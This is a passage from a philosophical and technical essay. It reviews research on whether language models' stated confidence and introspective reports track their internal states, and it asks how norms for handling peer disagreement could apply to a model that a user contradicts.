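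This is consistent with the finding that confidence predicts abstention. A model could abstain more often on questions where it is less confident and still fail to become more careful when the penalty for mistakes rises. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave their models a threshold or a plain warning, whereas Wang and colleagues gave theirs only a penalty, and the models may have failed to work out the threshold from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions might also fit the models' internal probabilities better than their stated ones.

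Acting on stated confidence would not have helped these models as much as one might expect, either. On the same exam, stated confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues calculated how each model would have scored if an outside program had applied the correct rule to its stated confidence. At the higher penalties, every model would have done better but still scored below zero, the score for abstaining every time.

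Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, is among the newest models in these studies, and stronger ones have appeared since. Experiments on activations use older models because they require access to a model's internals. The models in Orgad's study date from 2023 and 2024, and Gemma 3 dates from early 2025. It is unclear how far the results apply to current systems.

### What reaches stated confidence

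Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared each rating with the output probability of the chosen answer. Across questions, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135. One reason is that the ratings often cluster at 8 or 10, so they do little to distinguish more probable answers from less probable ones.

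Instruction tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.287 for tuned models, compared with 0.191 for untuned ones. Among untuned models, larger ones had a closer match between stated confidence and output probability, but among tuned models the match stayed the same or got worse with size.

Stated confidence can be informative even if it only weakly matches output probabilities, since it might reflect something else that predicts correctness. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found discrimination of 0.956 and 0.937 for models from two families on 100 trivia questions, after correcting mistakes in the answer key. These figures are high, but the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different answers could have changed the figures considerably.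 When the experimenters asked again about the same answers in equivalent words, 4% to 9% of the ratings crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning give a reader more chances to see doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisively such models worded each step with three measures of internal confidence. They found frequent mismatches, and training a model to reason did not by itself reduce them. The three measures also gave different results. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, average confidence across steps was 0.82 on a measure that used activations, 0.61 on one that used output probabilities alone, and 0.70 on one that checked whether the model would produce the same step again. A claim that a model's words do not match its internal confidence therefore depends on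 the measure used.

### How models compute stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, whether a model's stated confidence merely repeats how probable its words were. If it did, it would be a measure of fluency. They also investigated whether the model works out its confidence when asked for it or earlier, while answering.

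Their method relies on the fact that a language model processes text from left to right. In their prompts, the request for a confidence rating came after the answer and a line break, so the activations at the line break could not depend on the request. Yet steering those activations changed the rating, as did replacing them with activations from another question. When the experimenters replaced the line-break activations for a question on which Gemma had high confidence with those from a question on which it had low confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged.

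They then blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Blocking attention from the position that produces the rating to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking an unrelated position. With a short prompt, blocking its attention to the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings. Gemma had apparently computed an assessment as it finished answering and retrieved it later, though perhaps not only through the line break.

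Six measures based on output probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, not just how fluently the model produced it.

This is evidence against the simplest form of premise (3), on which a model can rely only on fluency, but it doesn't show that the evaluation is good. Gemma's stated confidence had a discrimination of 0.71 on trivia questions, compared with 0.75 for the average output probability of the answer. "Fit" could also reflect familiar patterns. Warsaw fits a question about a Polish chemist's birthplace very well, even if the model has learned nothing about where this chemist was born.

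Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the point at which information about accuracy gets lost. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. The accuracy probe predicted well, with a correlation of 0.80 in one Qwen model, even though that model had not been asked about its confidence. But the two probes relied on directions in the activations that were almost at right angles. Most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this result is less striking than it sounds. It does suggest that the model has no single quantity that serves both as a forecast of its accuracy and as the source of its stated confidence.

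Miao and Ungar then read the accuracy signal with a probe and steered the model's stated confidence to match it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The information was therefore available in the model, but an outside program was needed to extract it. They also found that asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence at the same time worsened the mismatch between its confidence and accuracy. In the Qwen model, the directions for confidence and accuracy were then largely opposite.

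Overconfidence may have a fairly specific source. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had got wrong with high confidence. They replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and traced what changed inside each model as it rated its confidence. They found that a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, raised the model's confidence in wrong answers. Steering these components reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model.

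Better calibration would not necessarily help the model decide which answers to defend. A model that is right on a fifth of the questions could be perfectly calibrated by stating 20% confidence every time. That would be more honest on average, but it would give the model no more reason to defend the answer 1911 than to defend a date it had made up.

### Training models to state their confidence

Steering requires someone to intervene each time the model runs, whereas training could make the change permanent. Training can aim for correctness, so that answers the model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It can also aim to make the model's stated confidence match its internal signal, whether or not that signal is accurate.

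Some researchers train models for correctness with a proper scoring rule, which gives a model the best expected score when it states the actual chance that it is right. One example is the squared penalty for inaccuracy, under which someone who is 0.7 confident expects to do best by stating 0.7.

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) trains a model to match its stated confidence to its internal signal. It uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair of responses more probable. This training helps most when the internal signal is better calibrated than the stated confidence. If it is not, the model would learn to report a misleading signal faithfully. Training also affected accuracy, because some of the preferred responses contained wrong answers. Accuracy hardly changed in a Gemma model, fell in a Mistral model and rose in a Llama model.

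Stated confidence could also track self-consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state this as its confidence. The preregistered experiment had a negative result, and the method worked only after a later change, so the positive result needs to be repeated on new data before anyone relies on it.

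Self-consistency also can't reveal errors that a model repeats every time, however well the model is trained to report it. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A model that reported its consistency perfectly would have expressed full confidence in those six wrong answers.

Even if either kind of training succeeded, it would change only what the model reports. Stated confidence did little to guide decisions in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so a model might learn to report 40% confidence in a date and still defend the date as firmly as before.

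### Correct answers and supported answers

All of these signals predict whether an answer is correct, not whether it is justified. An experimenter training a probe would mark the "Warsaw" answers for Marie Curie and for the obscure chemist Jan Nowak as correct, and would not count it as an error if the probe rated both equally highly.

Over many questions, though, evidence that a signal tracks correctness is indirect evidence that it also tracks support, at least where unsupported answers are usually wrong. If only a fifth of Polish chemists were born in Warsaw, a model that answered "Warsaw" for every obscure one would be wrong four times out of five. A signal that separates correct answers from incorrect ones well would have to be low for most of these answers, and it would also be low for the lucky one about Nowak unless it could somehow detect the luck.

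The connection between a model's internal signal and the quality of its grounds fails in at least two kinds of case. In one, a model has learned a false date from many dependable sources that all repeated the same error. Its confidence could then be justified, and a low signal would be a better guide to the truth than to the quality of its grounds. Some of the consistent errors that are hard to detect with probes may be of this kind, although others may come merely from a common misconception.

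A confidence signal might also depend on how familiar the subject is. Models can answer many questions about Marie Curie, so high confidence is usually appropriate when a question mentions her. But the signal could stay high when a user asks for the name of her childhood piano teacher, even if the model had learned nothing about it. Such a signal would distinguish well between questions the model can and can't answer when a test mixes famous and obscure people, but it would fail on obscure details about famous people, where it is most needed.

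Experimenters could separate correctness from support by studying only correct answers. They could sort these using the test of altering a document, or teach a model some invented facts and have it guess others. If the model's internal signal were higher for supported answers than for lucky guesses, and steering that signal changed whether the model maintained an answer, that would be strong evidence against premise (3). Orgad's probes and the abstention experiments are similar, but they only distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

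## Tests of whether language models can introspect

If a model can introspect, it could also use introspection to tell its justified answers from its merely fluent ones. The obvious test is to ask the model about itself, but it can answer correctly without introspecting. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, a type of neural network, because it learned to say so in training. Similarly, suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then say correctly whether she has a fever, but Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this isn't introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

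### Privileged access

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact better than an outsider with the same inputs and outputs. Researchers differ over what else the outsider may use. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), the outsider is a stronger model that also has the first model's training data. Song and colleagues let the outsider use any method that takes no more computation than the model's own.

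In the argument about disagreement, access is the ability to tell whether one's belief is justified, which is different from privileged access. A model might have privileged access to the word it is about to write but be unable to tell whether anything supports that word. It might also infer from Jan Nowak's obscurity that its answer about Nowak's birthplace is probably a guess. Anyone who read the question could infer this, but the model could still use it in deciding whether to yield to a user. So premise (3) could be false even if models had no privileged access.

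Privileged access matters when two questions look equally hard to an outside observer, but the model has learned the answer to only one of them, as can happen with the birthplaces of two equally famous people.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what they would do, without writing out the reply first. For example, a model had to give the second letter of the reply it would make if asked for the next animal in a list. The experimenters then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two models' predictions about the first on new sets of questions.

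Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap. Before they were trained to make these predictions, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

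In another test, the experimenters changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the objection that a model may predict itself best because of differences between the two models, not because it introspects. When each model was also tested on predicting the other, neither was the better predictor overall. But each model's guesses may resemble its own behaviour because the same network produces both. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would reply and then read off the second letter of that reply. Similarly, someone asked what she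 would say if asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris" by thinking about France, without examining her own mind.

This kind of simulation would not help with premise (3), because a model that simulated its replies about Curie and Nowak would get "Warsaw" both times, and that result would not show what had produced either answer.

In an experiment closer to disagreement, Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Its predictions were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama could learn to predict when it tends to change its answers, but it did no better than another model. The experiment did not test whether Llama changed the answers it should have changed.

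### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, directly changed models' internal states and asked whether they noticed, a method called concept injection. To find how a model represents bread, for instance, the experimenter asks it to "Tell me about bread", records its activations just before it replies, and subtracts its average activations for other words. In a separate prompt, the experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts and asks whether it detects one, then adds the difference to its activations while it responds.

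To succeed, the model had to name the right concept and report detecting a thought before it mentioned that concept. The order mattered because the model could otherwise have started writing about bread and inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the injection at the best strength and in the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it would normally answer with no.

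An injected concept can affect the model's words even when the model doesn't report an injection. After an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining about injected thoughts, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept. This test is closer to an ordinary disagreement, since a user who disputes a date doesn't tell the model what kind of internal fault to look for.

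Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to what happens after an objection. The experimenter inserted "bread" as the model's reply in a context where the word made no sense. On the next turn, Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. But if the experimenter had injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it tended to say that it had intended the word. So the model seems to have used its earlier internal state as well as the written conversation. This ability could help a model reassess an answer after pushback. However, the model recovered only whether it had been inclined to say the word. That wouldn't distinguish a correct date from one it had confidently made up, because it would be just as inclined to say either.

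### Which internal states a model can report

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that a person can describe her plans for a shopping trip but not how her brain adjusts her posture. The research it summarises, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division inside Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers averaged over many contexts to find the direction in the model's activations that most directly made it more likely to say that word, immediately or later. Typically only about 25 of these directions were noticeably active at once, and together they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

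These directions had a large effect on what the model reported. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, swapping the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" changed its answer from "soccer" to "rugby". They then split fuller representations of such concepts into the part along these directions, about 6 to 7% of each representation, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the substituted item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

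The researchers also ran a version of concept injection in which the model named the injected concept in most trials. This was easier than Lindsey's test because they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to say what the thought was.

Information can also guide what a model writes without determining what it reports. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now said the passage was in French when asked about its language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. A model might similarly treat supported and fluent answers differently while giving a false account of why. That would be enough to follow a norm as the three-year-old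 does when she insists that the cat is under the bed.

A model may also be able to report things that it doesn't represent in a reportable form until asked. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, it kept the lines to about the right length, but no numbers appeared along the reportable directions. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. So if a model never mentions how well supported its answers are, this may be because nobody has asked.

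The model came closest to assessing its own performance when the researchers told it not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. It usually represented the forbidden concept anyway. In 93% of these trials, words such as "failure" also became active, but they never did when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers call this a possible "trace of metacognition", or monitoring of one's own thinking. But they admit that the instruction itself, rather than the failure to follow it, might have activated these words.

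An internal sign of conflict may also have no effect on what the model says. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin a reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" became strongly active internally, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they made it begin with a factual error, it nearly always corrected the error or stopped.

### Explanations that do not need introspection

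Comşa and Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a model introspects whenever one of its internal states causes it to describe that state accurately. Their example was a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly said whether its temperature setting, which controls randomness, was high or low. Song and colleagues suspected that the model had simply judged how odd its sentence was. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at a range of temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Their reports were no more accurate than guessing or than other models' judgements of the same sentences.

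This is good evidence against Comşa and Shanahan's example, but it has little bearing on premise (3). The temperature setting takes effect only after the network has calculated its scores, so the activations behind a word contain no record of it, and the model can only infer it from the text. The experiments with probes showed that a model's activations do contain information about whether its answers are correct, so a model that can't report its temperature may still be able to detect doubtful answers.

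Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, criticise tests that concern models' activations. In one test, models learned from examples to predict labels that the experimenters had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well.

Another test is closer to disagreement. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France reads text saying that the capital is Rome. The experimenters measure how strongly the model represents each answer, sort the measurements into three levels, and ask the model to predict the level. For the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 57%. A model's apparent reports of how strongly it represents Paris may therefore reflect only how well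 known the places are.

Singh and colleagues also added a condition to Lindsey's experiment. They left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, correctly detecting some injections with few false alarms. But in the new condition they often reported an injection when the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The models may just have been reacting to anything unusual.

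This explanation may not cover all of Lindsey's results. Singh and colleagues could not test the same Claude model, and naming the injected concept requires more than detecting an anomaly. However, once a model begins to report a thought, the injection could directly influence which word it produces.

If models can detect only that a state is unusual, this ability would be a poor guide to whether their confidence is justified. A merely fluent answer such as "Warsaw" is not unusual, so models would be more likely to flag an answer that was surprising but well supported.

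Singh and colleagues also think that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access: the model must represent a state as its own, not merely react to it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity passed a threshold could be accurate without representing its state in this way. Lindsey sets a similar requirement and claims only indirect evidence that models meet it. But a model could follow a norm of disagreement without meeting this requirement, if a simple threshold made it defend answers that were supported and withdraw those that were merely fluent.

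*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states. In neurofeedback, a person sees a score calculated from her brain activity and tries to raise it without knowing what it measures. In this study, four Llama and Qwen models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score that a probe had calculated from its activations, such as a rating of how positive the sentence seemed. In the sentiment test, the probe's reading rose in much the same way whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random. Some combinations of model and dataset showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

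This negative result is limited evidence against a model's ability to follow Kelly's norm, because the norm does not require a model to change its internal states at will. The models also had to work out from the scores alone what to change.

### What a test of justified confidence would have to vary

Detecting an injected concept is very different from detecting that one's confidence is unjustified. Injection adds something foreign to the model's activations, but the activations may look normal when an answer lacks support.

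None of these experiments varied how well supported a model's answers were while keeping its confidence the same. Researchers could do this by making two copies of a model and inventing two chemists, Nowak and Lis. They would train one copy on documents that say Nowak was born in Warsaw and mention Lis without giving his birthplace, and train the other on the same documents with the names swapped. Both copies might well answer "Warsaw" for both men. The researchers could repeat this with many pairs of names, select the cases in which a copy was equally confident of both answers, and ask that copy which answer it had learned and which it had guessed. Since each man's birthplace would appear in one copy's training documents but not the other's, an outsider who saw only the questions and answers could do no better than chance.

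A copy that did better than chance would have privileged access to whether its answer had support. The researchers would still need to check that its reports depended on that support, for example by disrupting the learned fact inside the model and seeing whether the report changed. They could also tell the model that it was an expert on Lis. This might raise its confidence without adding support for its answer, so a model that then claimed to have learned Lis's birthplace would be reporting only how confident it was. A user would also have to object to both answers, because the norm is about which answers the model defends.

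This would test whether a model can tell that it has support, but not whether it can tell good support from bad. To test that, researchers could teach one copy Nowak's birthplace from encyclopedia articles and the other from a gossip site, training both until they were equally confident. The copies would then be like Goldman's two Sallys. If training left no trace of where the fact came from, neither copy could tell how good its source had been.

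### Human confabulation

Models should not have to meet a standard that people also fail. According to Singh and colleagues, Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people often confabulate explanations of their own behaviour, making them up while sincerely believing them. For example, someone might buy a jar of jam because it was at eye level and say that she chose it for the flavour. Singh and colleagues also cite 1997 research by Koriat, which found that people who seem to have insight into their own memory may be relying on shallow cues such as familiarity. Someone might feel sure that she knows where Curie was born largely because she has heard Curie's name so often. This is much like the fault that premise (3) attributes to language models.

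Knowing whether your confidence is justified requires knowing what it depends on, and people confabulate about this kind of question. A juror, for example, may be unable to tell whether the fingerprints convinced her or only the large screen on which she saw them. So if language models cannot reliably say what their confidence depends on, they share this limitation with people.

Running the experiment with Nowak and Lis on people too could show whether models are worse at this than people. Half the volunteers would read where Nowak was born and see only Lis's name, and the other half would do the reverse. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone to name both birthplaces and say which answers were guesses. People would probably identify their guesses better than chance, partly because they sometimes remember learning a fact. It is unclear whether training gives a model anything comparable.

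## Lackey's personal information and what a model has in its place

On Besong's account of Lackey's norm, a thinker who disagrees with an apparent peer need not revise her belief at all if her confidence was already highly justified and she has personal information that breaks the symmetry between them. This information is ordinary self-knowledge, such as knowing that she slept well and has not been drinking. People may still know such things even if they cannot say what their confidence depends on.

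If a thinker had good reason to be very sure of her belief, and can rule out many things that might have gone wrong with her but cannot rule them out for her peer, then it is more likely that something has gone wrong with him. She may then stop treating him as a peer on this question, and his disagreement no longer gives her reason to revise her belief. Lackey offered this as an alternative to two positions, one on which a thinker can rationally keep her belief when a peer disagrees and one on which she cannot. In Lackey's view, how much a disagreement should move a thinker depends on the case.

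Confidence can be highly justified without being certain. Besong notes that Lackey seems to require a small revision when confidence is only moderately high, but that she doesn't explain how to tell moderately high confidence from very high confidence.

### Why a favourite restaurant differs from a restaurant bill

In one of Lackey's cases, she has lived in Chicago for fifteen years and often eats at My Thai on Michigan Avenue. Her neighbour Jack, who has lived there just as long and also eats there, tells her that the restaurant is on State Street. Before this, neither had any reason to doubt the other's memory. Most people think she may stay as confident as she was, and would say the same if a friend insisted that 2 + 2 = 5. But they don't think this about the friends who worked out a restaurant bill in their heads, one getting $43 and the other $45.

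In all of these cases, the thinker knows more about her own condition than about the other person's. Lackey attributes the different verdicts to how highly justified the thinker's confidence was before the disagreement, and years of visits to My Thai justify more confidence than one quick sum.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, largely shares these intuitions. He describes another version of the bill case in which he does the sum on paper and on a calculator, checks it in several ways and gets $43 every time. His friend seems to have been just as careful, but she announces $45. He thinks he should remain confident here too.

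Lackey takes such cases to refute Independence, the principle that bars a thinker from using the disputed reasoning to discount the other person. Christensen replies that the thinker can discount his friend without using it. Two careful people with calculators almost never get different answers to such an easy sum, so something strange has probably happened. One of them might be drunk, joking, or not really checking. The thinker can rule out most of these possibilities for himself but not for his friend, so she is more likely to be wrong. He could have planned this reasoning before the bill arrived, since it doesn't depend on the answer being $43. Christensen also widens personal information to include sincerity, because the thinker knows that he isn't lying about his answer for fun but can't be as sure about her.

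However, he had the same information about himself when he did the sum in his head, and it hardly helped him there. A formula shows why. Suppose each friend has the same chance, *s*, of making an ordinary slip and the same chance, *f*, of being affected by something strange. Let *r* be the share of the strange possibilities that Christensen cannot rule out for himself. Ignoring the small chance that both went wrong, the odds that his friend made the mistake are

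(*s* + *f*) / (*s* + *rf*) to 1

For the mental sum, *s* might be 5%, *f* 0.1% and *r* one tenth. The odds are then 1.02 to 1, or almost even. After all the checking, *s* might be one in a million, and the odds rise to nearly 10 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Christensen's point that personal information matters much only when ordinary slips are rarer than strange faults.

This explains why neither of Lackey's two conditions is enough without the other. High justified confidence usually comes with a reliable method, which makes slips rare, and when a slip does occur, personal information helps to show who made it. The explanation also fits the My Thai case, since people seldom forget where their favourite restaurant is.

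Vavova (2013), in *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement*, thinks it is a mistake to exempt beliefs merely because the believer is rationally very confident. She argues that disagreement matters less when confidence should be low, for example because the evidence is hard to assess. This is compatible with Christensen's explanation. A disagreement about 2 + 2 is significant because it shows that something has gone badly wrong with someone, but the believer can keep her belief if she has information that it is probably the other person.

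### What the norm requires a thinker to know

Kelly's norm requires that the evidence support the belief, and philosophers disagree about whether the thinker must also be able to tell that it does. Lackey's norm explicitly requires information about oneself. So even someone who rejects premise (2), and thinks that agents can follow norms whose conditions they cannot check, still has to ask whether a language model has any personal information.

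Besong points out that a thinker can have personal information without having beliefs about her cognitive health as such. She need only know that she hasn't been drinking, and she can remember this without being able to judge whether her belief is justified. A model might therefore have some personal information even if it had no access to its own justification.

Lackey's other condition may not require access either. In *Disagreement* (2024), Diego Machuca discusses her example of two roommates who disagree about whether a friend is sitting at their table. One denies it because somebody has secretly given him a drug that makes him hallucinate without noticeable signs. Lackey grants that, from his own point of view, his belief is as reasonable as the other roommate's. But she says the two beliefs are not equally justified, because the processes that produced them are not equally reliable.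 By this standard, a model's confidence in 1911 could be highly justified even if the model could not tell that it was.

In this case, Christensen's explanation requires more than Lackey's. He has to reason from the fact that his method was reliable, so he must know what it was and roughly how often it fails. A model that recalled 1911 might satisfy Lackey's first condition and still be unable to reason this way.

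### Twins, holograms and Bergmann's weaker view

Besong argues that Lackey's norm makes it too easy to dismiss evidence. In his version of a well-known case, Keith sees a man steal a library book by hiding it under his coat. Keith is sure the man is Tom Grabit, whom he has often seen in his classes. He calls out "Tom", and the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence, who knows Tom equally well, says it was not Tom. Tom had told Terence that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away. Terence adds that Tom is said to have an identical twin, John, who may have been in the library.

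Keith's confidence was highly justified before he and Terence spoke, and he knows more about his own condition than about Terence's. If those two facts always protect a belief, Keith may remain as sure as before. Besong calls this the strong reading of Lackey's norm, and he thinks her clearest statements commit her to it. He thinks Keith would be dogmatic if he lost no confidence.

Lackey could reply that Terence is no longer Keith's peer, since Terence knows about the twin. But Keith also has evidence that Terence lacks, because he saw the man's face and watched the man run on hearing the name. Besong thinks the two sets of evidence are roughly equal.

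Lackey could also limit her norm to the bare fact of disagreement and leave out any new evidence that the other person reveals. Besong objects that she meant it for ordinary disputes, in which people often have different evidence. The disagreement and the new evidence are also hard to separate, because how much a person's evidence counts depends partly on how far one trusts her. In another of Lackey's cases, she is sure that something flew past a library window, but her friend Eva, who was also looking out, says that nothing did. Lackey thinks she may conclude that something is the matter with Eva. Besong then has Eva explain that engineering students have been testing holograms around campus, including one of a bird, which are visible only from certain angles. Someone who has already decided that Eva is confused can dismiss this explanation too.

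Besong considers an amended norm, on which a thinker may hold firm unless the other person's evidence, if true, would defeat her belief. It would require people to yield too much. If you and Joe have both used calculators, and you got $12 while he got $15, his evidence is that he did the calculation correctly. If that were true, your answer would be wrong, so the amended norm requires you to suspend judgement, though Lackey and most others think you need not.

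Christensen's explanation suggests a better amendment, on which personal information counts only against the faults it helps to rule out. Personal information helps by ruling out explanations on which the thinker herself is at fault. Keith's sobriety cannot rule out that he saw John, because a sober man would have made the same mistake. Similarly, being wide awake does not help anyone distinguish a bird from a good hologram. Besong's cases refute the strong reading, but not this amended norm.

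Besong also describes a moderate reading, which he associates with the philosopher Michael Bergmann. On this reading, high justified confidence and personal information protect a belief only if the most rational response in the circumstances is to think the other person is mistaken. Bergmann's principle is that a disagreement defeats a belief if and only if the thinker seriously doubts, or should seriously doubt, that she is the more trustworthy of the two on this occasion.

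Bergmann does not give a general rule for when the thinker should have this doubt, and Besong complains that his view therefore gives little help with difficult cases. Besong sees a dilemma for anyone who tries to supply the rule. If the thinker is allowed to rely on her original reasoning, she can nearly always conclude that the other person is wrong, as on the strong reading. If she is not, the view might no longer allow her to hold firm about My Thai. But Christensen holds firm about the carefully checked bill without relying on his original reasoning, so the second option may be less of a problem than Besong fears.

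On Bergmann's principle, actual doubt is enough to defeat a belief, even if the thinker has no good reason for the doubt. A model that loses confidence whenever a user objects could therefore easily lose justification, if it has beliefs at all. If it seriously doubts its answer of 1911 merely because a user has typed "that's wrong", its belief in that answer is no longer justified.

### Whether people have the information they need

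Machuca doubts that personal information can often settle disputes, even between people. Jack also feels well, is sure where My Thai is, and knows more about himself than about his neighbour. If each dismisses the other on these grounds, at least one is mistaken, and Machuca asks what entitles either to assume that it is the other. People with delusions or false memories are typically unaware of them, so feeling well is little evidence that one has neither.

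Lackey answers that only one of the two, herself or Jack, has highly justified confidence. Machuca finds this unsatisfying because neither can tell which one it is. But both could reasonably hold firm, because each has information the other lacks. In the same way, two card players can both reasonably expect to win when each has seen only her own strong hand. This reply gets weaker as Lackey and Jack exchange information. Once Jack has told her that he slept well and takes no medication, her only remaining advantage is that she might doubt his word.

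Machuca also cites research on the limits of self-knowledge. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are poor judges of their own visual imagery and emotions, and do not know whether they dream in colour. This has little bearing on Lackey's examples, because knowing whether one has had a drink doesn't require this kind of introspection. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning have a more relevant finding, that people who did badly on tests greatly overestimated their performance, partly because they lacked the skill to recognise good work. Such people can be wrong about whether their confidence is justified even if they are right about being sober and awake.

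Machuca's *Personal Information as Symmetry Breaker in Disagreements* (2021) also argues that, in real disputes, what people do not know about their opponents is a reason to doubt that personal information can break the tie. For Lackey, the same ignorance favours the thinker's own view. It can support either conclusion, because not knowing how Jack has spent his day leaves open both that he has been drinking and that he has just walked past My Thai's new premises on State Street.

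### What a model can check about itself

A model's personal information would be facts about its own condition that bear on whether it answered well and that the user lacks. Some of these facts are in the text the model processes.

Companies often give a model instructions that users cannot see. The model can check whether these instructions include playing a character who gets dates wrong. If they do not, it can rule out one way its answer might be deliberately false, which is a modest counterpart of Christensen's knowledge that he is not joking.

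The model can also check which tools it called and what they returned. If it looked up Curie on the Nobel Prize website before answering, the result may still be in its context, the text available to it, even if the user never saw it. This is like remembering that one used a calculator. In the formula, such information reduces *s*, the chance of an ordinary slip, whereas knowing that one is sober reduces *r*, which helps very little unless *s* is also low.

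A biography that the user pasted in is different because she can read it as well as the model can. It may be excellent evidence for 1911, but it gives the model no advantage in self-knowledge.

If the answer came from a calculation, the model can redo it. Subtracting 1903 from 1911 again gives new support for "eight", even if the steps the model first wrote had no influence on its answer. A second attempt is less useful against a mistake the model makes consistently.

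Gaps in training are harder to find. Someone who has never studied chemistry usually knows she hasn't, but a model has no record of what its training text left out. Its developers may tell it when that text ends, which would help with recent events but not with the birthplace of Jan Nowak.

A model also cannot ordinarily tell whether someone has manipulated its input. A forged biography looks like any other text, and so does a web page altered before the model retrieved it. Rereading the page will not reveal the forgery, though a second source might. People are no better off when skilfully deceived, so this limitation alone does not set models apart. But a person normally has a lifetime of other experience to compare with the forged page, while a model answering about an obscure person may have only the page.

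### Faults that Claude's users noticed first

The infrastructure that runs a model can also impair it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), also records an investigation into degraded quality that found root causes.

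- A routing error from 5 August sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
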